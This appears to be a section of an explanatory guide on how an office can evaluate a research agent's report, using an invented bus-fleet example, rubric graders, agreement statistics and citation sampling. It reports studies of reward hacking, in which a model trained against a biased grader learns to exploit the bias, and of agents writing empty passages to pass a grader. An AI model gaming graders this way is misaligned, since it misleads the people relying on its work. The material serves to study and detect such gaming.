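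The office may overestimate what others can infer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HealthBench questions, three kinds of model-written rubric for each question covered 6%, 41% and 50% of the physicians' requirements, although the models were older. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of financial research, the comparison systems named 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when specific values didn't have to match. An agent can often guess that a topic matters, but not which period or threshold the office has chosen.

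To check its judgement, the office could give the brief to two colleagues and ask what the report must contain. If neither mentions a hidden requirement, the office should disclose it unless it can show how careful work on the stated aim would reveal it. The battery requirement might stay hidden even if both colleagues forgot it, since anyone who researches the running costs should come across the replacement. The office should disclose the 12-year period if neither colleague mentions it, because work on the stated aim would not reveal it.

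After a disappointing report arrives, almost any requirement can seem to follow from the aim. The office should therefore choose the hidden items beforehand and write a reason beside each one, such as "the brief asks for the total cost over 12 years". If it can't give a reason, the item belongs in the brief.

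## Choosing a grader and measuring its errors

A grader has to decide which rubric items the agent's report meets, however much of the rubric the agent has seen. The transport office can grade the report itself, hire an outside expert, use a model or have several models vote. These graders can check different things, so the office can use different graders for different items.

| Grader | What it can check | Cost | Typical errors |
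|---|---|---|---|
| The office's staff | Facts in the city's own records, and whether the advice answers the question | Staff time | Trusting technical claims they can't judge |
| An outside expert | Whether the assumptions are realistic, and what the report overlooks | Usually the highest | Applying a personal standard instead of the item |
| One model | Whether the text contains what an item requires and, if it can open sources, whether they agree | Very low | Accepting part of a requirement, or adding one that isn't there |
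| A panel of different models | The same | Several times that of one model | Mistakes that most members share |

Experts aren't a fixed standard either. Jiang and colleagues describe a rubric for the clinical reasoning in doctors' notes. Its original studies found only moderate agreement between raters, with coefficients of 0.53 to 0.64 where 1 is perfect. That was good enough for feedback but not for high-stakes decisions. A revised version reached 0.84. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first figure gives the model credit for matching any one expert, even when the others disagree.

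### Reading agreement figures

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can be high for a grader that does no work. If reports meet 90% of the items, a grader that credits everything agrees with a careful person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks "yes". For the grader that credits everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

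*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 grader models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. For every model, raw agreement was between 34 and 41 points higher than kappa. The measures have different scales, so the gap isn't itself an error, but someone who reads 85% as "nearly always right" will trust the grader too much.

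Kappa combines both kinds of grading error into one number, but a delegator needs to measure them separately. The false credit rate is the share of unmet items that the grader credits, and the false refusal rate is the share of met items that it refuses to credit.

When the writer is trying to pass, false credit matters more than false refusal. The main exception is a must-pass item, where one false refusal rejects the whole report. False credit is harder to catch because nobody objects to it, whereas an agent whose sound passage fails will rewrite it or object, and then someone looks again. Retries also make false credit more likely. If a grader credits an empty passage 5% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries ten different empty passages has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one passes.

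### People and models on the same reports

*ResearchRubrics* compared human and model verdicts on reports from commercial research agents. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 rubric items, with 20 to 43 items per prompt. Building it took more than 2,800 hours of human work. One person wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. These contributors had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but weren't necessarily specialists. Item weights run from −5 to +5, and items that describe faults, such as false statements and digressions, have negative weights.

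The grader can mark an item as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). For two-level grading, the researchers counted partly satisfied items as not satisfied.

| Research agent (2025) | Three-level score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

About half of the failures involved either requirements that the prompt left unstated or the synthesis of information. All three agents are from 2025, so the scores don't describe current agents. Newer scores on DeepResearch Bench II reach 56.1%, but they are for different items, so they can't show whether agents have improved.

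Nine people graded the 303 reports, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing reports any better.

However, much of that improvement comes from guessing being easier with fewer levels. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The models scored a little over 0.2 above guessing in both cases. Two levels are still simpler to audit, but on penalty items they mean that a fault that is only partly present brings no deduction.

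Most disagreements between people and models concerned unstated requirements, partly because the benchmark has so many of them. The rate of disagreement per item was slightly higher for references and synthesis, where the grader has to decide how much is enough. It was lower for the items with the largest weights, which is more encouraging than the low agreement *Autorubric* found on core items in the best system's reports.

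The wording of the items also affected agreement. Short examples inside an item raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a model rewrote the items with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, hardly better than guessing. The office should therefore not use items a model has expanded until it has tested them.

### How accurate newer models are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) presents RuVerBench, which tests graders one item at a time. It has 1,615 items on research reports, taken from *ResearchRubrics* and two other benchmarks, and 843 on the work of coding agents. The reports average about 7,100 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of the labels (kappa 0.81). The researchers settled the rest by going back to the text.

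The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item for both groups together. At the researchers' reference rate of $49 an hour, that is about $10 per item. Reports alone would probably cost less, since the coding records are much longer.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met items that the grader marks as met and the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. A grader that marks every item as met scores 50%.

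| Grader, on research reports | Overall | Facts | Logic | Numbers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 91.0% | 86.4% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 86.3% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 52.2% | 53.4% | 51.3% | 49.7% |

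The two human groups averaged 94.5%, so the best model did as well as people at this task. The human score is somewhat inflated because the final labels came from those groups' own verdicts. The task was also easier than the one a delegator's grader faces, because the researchers had removed ambiguous items and items that combined several conditions. The test covers only whether a report meets the item as written, not whether its facts are true.

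Frontier models' two main errors were accepting part of a requirement as the whole and adding a requirement of their own, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the software filter. In one example of the first error, an item required a table row to give a study's title, its statistical test and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B credited a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In another, all the information had to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report's stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text.

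How strict a model is depends on the task. On reports, GPT-5.4 tended to accept near-matches, but on coding work it often treated optional conditions as mandatory. Telling graders to be strict didn't reliably help. On a subset of about 320 report items, a strict prompt made four of the six models tested less accurate and raised the accuracy of the other two by at most a point.

### Repeated votes and panels

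Asking one model several times and taking the majority verdict corrects only its occasional mistakes. If the model gets an item right with probability $p$, independently each time, the majority of three votes is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If each vote is right with probability $p=0.9$, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability 0.97, but for $p=0.3$ that falls to 0.22. Voting therefore makes errors more likely on items the grader usually gets wrong. On research reports, using up to nine votes never gained more than 1.2 points. On coding work, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the items, and with nine votes it got none of those right.

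A panel of different models can correct one model's habitual error if the others don't share it. On reports, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1%. If the figure is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, that is still more than the 4% or so expected from independent graders with these error rates, so some items apparently mislead several models at once.

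A panel may also do no better than its best member. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models graded answers to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for their majority vote. Using the panel would still have avoided the risk of choosing Kimi alone. The panel's agreement with the consensus varied far more by criterion, from 0.34 to 0.97, so finding the criteria with low agreement may help more than adding graders.

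*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes checking how closely the errors of a panel's members are correlated and how much accuracy the panel gains. Both checks require verdicts known to be right.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement between grader models to subjective criteria scored on rating scales, such as 1 to 5 for coherence. They break each criterion into yes/no questions, and report that this raised average agreement across 12 grader models by 0.45 and made the scores vary less. The answers also show which feature of a text lowered its score.

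Jiang and colleagues state that the 0.45 is raw agreement. If so, part of it comes from graders having fewer options, since two graders choosing at random would agree on half of yes/no questions but only a fifth of five-point ratings.

*CheckEval* defines this agreement as being among models, not between models and people. Lee and colleagues checked the scores against human judgements separately and found a strong correlation. Without such a check, agreement could mean that all the graders make the same mistake. For example, twelve models might all give credit for the bus price of €480,000 and overlook that it excludes the charger.

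*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that splitting criteria into checklists improved grading by models in some cases but not in others. Even the unhelpful items often resembled ones that people had written, so the human standards may be partly at fault.

### Planting a known bias

Real graders respond to length, tone and layout all at once, which makes it hard to tell which weakness a trained model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting one known bias in the grader. In their setup, called CHERRL, one grader scores each answer against the rubric and a second looks only for the planted feature:

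$$\text{reward}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

$b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Training uses the sum, but the researchers track its two parts separately. They count the bias as found once the gap between reward and rubric score widens and the feature becomes common in high-scoring answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with four biases on each of two sets of tasks. The table shows the training step at which the model began to exploit each bias.

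| What the grader secretly rewards | Instruction-following tasks | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not found | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Not found |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

How soon a model finds a feature the grader favors seems to depend on how often that feature accompanies good answers early in training. Within each set of tasks, the model found features sooner if they went with good answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so rewarding good ones discouraged it at first. This pattern comes from six runs of one small model, but it suggests that a grader's most easily exploited biases are for things good reports also tend to have, such as tables and many citations. A short trial can miss a bias, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge.

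Although the self-praise bias was discovered late, training with it lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an agent could detect the exploitation from the training logs, without knowing about the bias or seeing the separate scores. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it appeared and searched for the step at which it spread. The best version of the agent found the problem in all six runs, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three of the six. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

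An office that regularly has agents revise reports for the same grader could make a similar comparison. If the highest-scoring reports increasingly share a phrase or a type of table that adds nothing to the advice, the grader may be rewarding it.

### Calibrating the grader

Before relying on a model's verdicts, the office can test them against its own:

1. Collect about 20 reports on the same or a similar brief, including several that a model wrote to pass the rubric with little substance. Graders that do well on ordinary answers can fail on answers written for them.
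2. Have two people grade every item without seeing the model's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. If they can't agree on what an item requires, reword it first.
3. Run the grader with the instructions it will use for the real report.
4. Count the false credits and false refusals for each item, and multiply the false credits by the item's weight.
5. Rewrite the worst items or give them to another grader, then test again on new reports.

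The error counts have to be separate for each rubric item. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that a reliability figure for a whole rubric can't show where a grader errs or in which direction, and that clustered errors can even raise the figure.

In the next example, which is invented, the office tests a model on 20 reports with its revised seven-item rubric. That makes 140 verdicts, which would take each person about seven hours at three minutes per verdict.

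| Item (weight) | Reports that fail it | False credits | Rate | Points wrongly given | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase costs with a source (3) | 9 | 1 | 11% | 3 | 1 |
| Running costs with a source (3) | 10 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| Buses beyond winter range (2) | 12 | 6 | 50% | 12 | 0 |
| Charging capacity per site (2) | 11 | 1 | 9% | 2 | 1 |
| Executive summary (1) | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
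| Diesel cost at which electric wins (2) | 14 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends the lower total (5) | 7 | 3 | 43% | 15 | 1 |
| **Total** | **68** | **14** | **21%** | **39** | **3** |

The model matches the office on 123 of 140 verdicts (88%), with a kappa of 0.76. Both figures look good, but two items account for 27 of the 39 points wrongly given. On winter range, the model credited 14 reports, six of them wrongly.

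The office reads the passages that the model quoted for those six and finds that the bus counts in the reports were based on the range in mild weather. It adds a sentence to the item: "A number based on the range at 20 °C gets no credit."

On the recommendation item, the model accepted the claim in three reports that their choice was cheaper, although their own cost tables showed the opposite. The item's wording is already clear, so the office gives it to a member of staff, who needs about a minute to compare the advice with the table. Of 20 new reports, 11 fail the reworded winter item, and the model wrongly passes one of them.

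Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Six false credits in 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%, though even the lower figure would justify a rewrite. The perfect result for the summary is weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader with a false credit rate of 45% would still get five out of five right about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 10% with the same confidence, the office would need 29 failing examples with no false credits. For an item that decides the outcome, the office can collect these examples with little effort by having a model write short passages that fail the item in different ways, and checking by hand that they do.

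## Deciding whether to accept the report

Once the transport office has a tested rubric and has measured its grader's errors, it can accept the report, return it with a list of defects or reject it. The order of the checks matters, because someone who knows that a report scored 83% will probably read it more kindly.

### The order of the checks

1. A colleague who hasn't seen the rubric or the score reads the whole report, then writes down what they would do on the strength of it and what worries them most.
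2. The office checks the must-pass items.
3. It checks the citations behind the recommendation and a random sample of the others.
4. The grader goes through the remaining items, and the office works out the score.
5. The office compares the score with the colleague's notes.

The colleague reads the report before seeing the rubric, because a rubric changes what a reader looks for. In Mahmoud et al., judges reversed their overall preference once they had a rubric. A model can grade the report in the meantime, as long as the colleague doesn't see the result.

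If the report fails a must-pass item, the office can't accept this version, and it can stop checking if the report can't be fixed. If it plans to return the report, it should finish the checks and send all the defects together. The office checks citations before the remaining items because many of those items assume the report's figures are correct.

### How many citations to check

Suppose the report has 60 cited claims and the sources don't support six of them. If the office checks 15 at random, 45 stay unchecked. The chance that the first unsupported claim is among those 45 is 45/60. If it is, the chance for the second is 44/59, and so on:

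$$\frac{45}{60}\cdot\frac{44}{59}\cdot\frac{43}{58}\cdot\frac{42}{57}\cdot\frac{41}{56}\cdot\frac{40}{55}\approx 0.16$$

The office would therefore miss all six about 16% of the time. If it checks 30, the product starts at 30/60 and ends at 25/55, which gives about 1%. The same calculation works for other numbers:

| Unsupported claims among 60 | Chance of missing all with 15 checked | With 30 checked |
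|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 1% |
| 12 | 2% | under 0.1% |

Finding no unsupported claims in a sample of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the report contained nine unsupported claims, the sample would still miss all of them 6% of the time.

Random sampling works for estimating how careful the agent was overall, but it is a poor way to find one particular error, as the first row shows. If the only unsupported claim is the price of an electric bus, 15 random checks will miss it three times out of four, and that price could decide the recommendation. The office should therefore use the table of claims and sources to check every claim that would change the advice if it were wrong, and sample evenly from the rest. It should draw the sample after the agent delivers the report, so that the agent can't know which citations will be checked.

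### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of how professionals judge finished work without a fixed rubric. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing legal briefs, care plans and financial models. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and based them on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

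For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the deliverables and gave written reasons. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes named itself.

When Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to a professional, the most common reason was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the data supplied. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic), and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's in another 23%. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so a report that loses to a professional's can still be usable.

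In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on that test, according to the same article. All these figures come from OpenAI, which also sells some of the models.

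Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but replaces the experts with model judges. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, but the next two models (1857 and 1856) are too close to separate from it. The ratings compare models with each other, so they can't show whether any of the work would satisfy a professional.

### Expert judgement compared with rubric scores

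An expert's first review of a GDPval task took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86, about a quarter of the $361 cost of having a professional do the task. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, but if an expert reviews each result and redoes every task where GPT-5's work wasn't judged better than the professional's, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work by hand. The speedup would be larger for an office that would accept "acceptable but subpar" work. A model can apply a rubric for far less money, but people first have to write and test it, so a rubric makes more sense for a series of reports than for a single one.

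**Consistency.** On GDPval, two experts agreed on which of two pieces of work was better in 70.8% of comparisons, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts in 65.7%. These figures count a tie against a win as half an agreement, and picking winners by coin toss would give 50%. Agreement was higher on rubric items. On Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, two experts agreed on 79.6% of verdicts, and a model agreed with experts on 80.2%. The two tests measure different things, however, and it is easier to agree on whether a memo states a tax rate than on which of two memos is better.

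**Resistance to superficial work.** Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to list in a rubric, but good layout may sway them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons in plain text, 46% in PDF and 48% in PowerPoint, and suggests that design may have influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the win rates aren't directly comparable across formats. A grader with a rubric can ignore layout if it receives plain text, but it will credit an empty passage if the rubric item allows it.

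Combining checklists with pairwise comparison covers some of the weaknesses of each. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, model judges use yes-or-no items for verifiable requirements and compare pairs of deliverables for analysis and presentation. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every item on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

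Neither method replaces the citation check. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the AA-Briefcase rubric grader judges citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed", because it never receives the source files. In Harvey LAB-AA, the company's stricter test for legal work, a deliverable that passes every item still gets zero if it contains a material hallucination.

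The office has only one report, so it would need a second for a blind comparison. It could give the same brief to a different agent, put both reports in the same format and ask the colleague which one they would rather take to the council. Being better than a poor report doesn't make the first one acceptable, but the second may cover something important that the first left out.

### When the score and the reading disagree

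If a report scores well but the colleague wouldn't use it, the colleague should write each objection as one sentence that points to a passage or an omission. The office then looks for a rubric item that covers the objection. If there is one, the grader misjudged that item, and the office corrects the verdict and the score. If there isn't, the rubric has a gap, and the office has to judge the fault by its effect on the decision.

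When a report scores badly but a colleague thinks it reads well, the office should first check the failed items with the most weight. The grader may have wrongly failed an item, or the item may not matter for this decision. The colleague may also be wrong. Experts agree on only about 71% of comparisons, so one person's impression isn't a reliable standard, and a missing calculation is easy to overlook in a well-written report.

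The office should decide on the report before it changes the rubric. If it rewrites the items first, it can word them to produce the verdict it already prefers, and the new score adds no evidence. It should record the decision and the reason, then add or reword the item for the next report and test it again.

### The verdict on the bus report

The report from the start of this example recommends replacing all 200 buses at once. The office checks it with its revised seven-item rubric. All the findings are invented.

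| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| First reading, by a depot manager | "I couldn't take this to the council. It tells us to replace every bus, but its own table says diesel is cheaper. It also forgets that the batteries last only eight years." |
| Must-pass items | The recommendation fails: the table gives €696,000 for an electric bus and €638,800 for a diesel one, and the report gives no reason for choosing the more expensive option. The sources behind the costs all exist. |
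| The eight claims behind the recommendation | Six hold. The electric price leaves out a €30,000 charger. Diesel's running cost of €0.54 per km comes from old accounts, and last year's accounts give €0.60. |
| 15 of the other 52 cited claims | One is unsupported, which suggests three or four in all. |
| Remaining items | The report doesn't state the charging capacity of each site. Ignoring the must-pass rule, it scores 8/18, or 44%. |
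| Score and reading compared | Both count against accepting the report. The rubric has no item on the age of the accounts or on replacing the batteries. |

The office can accept a report if it meets every must-pass item, the claims behind its advice prove correct when checked, and the remaining faults wouldn't change the decision. The office should return a report if the evidence is mostly sound and the office can specify what needs fixing. It should reject a report if the agent invented evidence that the advice depends on, answered a different question, or would have to start again.

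The bus report's main sources are real, and correcting it takes a few new figures and a new recommendation. The office therefore returns it for correction and names six defects: the recommendation, the charger, the old accounts, the batteries, the charging capacity and the unsupported citation.

### Checking a resubmission

The second version fixes all six. With the charger and €30,000 for new batteries, an electric bus costs €756,000 over 12 years, compared with €682,000 for a diesel one. The report now advises the city to keep its diesel buses until their running cost rises above €0.62 per km.

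That threshold is left over from the first version. With the new costs, electric becomes cheaper only when diesel reaches (756,000 − 250,000) ÷ 720,000, or about €0.70 per km. Nobody had listed the threshold as a defect, because it was correct for the old table. If the office rechecked only the failed items, the report would score 18/18, and the city might switch too early. The agent also replaced only the citation the office had named and left the other unsupported ones in place. The office should have written "one of 15 sampled citations fails, so check all the others".

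Agents can also damage parts of a report that nobody asked them to change. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their reports. The agents made about 90% or more of the requested changes. But when the feedback named one missing requirement, on average 31% of the items that the report had at least partly met scored lower after the revision. Even when the feedback was about formatting, 21% scored lower. Some of these drops may come from inconsistent grading by the model that scored both versions. One of the five agents rewrites the report from scratch at every turn (*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, 2026), which makes such losses easy to understand.

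Chen and colleagues found that agents did less damage to their reports when the feedback named several defects at once, which is another reason to send one complete list. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan cut the share of damaged items from 29.6% to 16.1% for OpenAI's agent, and giving the edits to a separate model cut it to 10.7%. Neither measure protected the citations, since the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 26 points with the plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 without these measures. Later rounds could also undo earlier repairs. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent met only 66% of the requirements named in all the feedback so far. These agents were from 2025 and some ran on small models, and newer ones may revise more carefully.

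For a resubmission, the office should recheck:

- the named defects and all the must-pass items
- every figure calculated from a number that changed, wherever it appears, including the summary
- all the other items, which a model can regrade cheaply in a new session
- any citation that the agent added or moved, and a new random sample of those nobody has checked
- every passage that differs from the previous version without a request from the office, which a program can list

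In the bus example, the agent corrects the threshold to €0.70 and checks its remaining citations. The office samples 15 of the 37 claims it hadn't checked and finds one that is still unsupported, about the history of charging plugs. The advice doesn't depend on that claim, so the office deletes the sentence and accepts the report.
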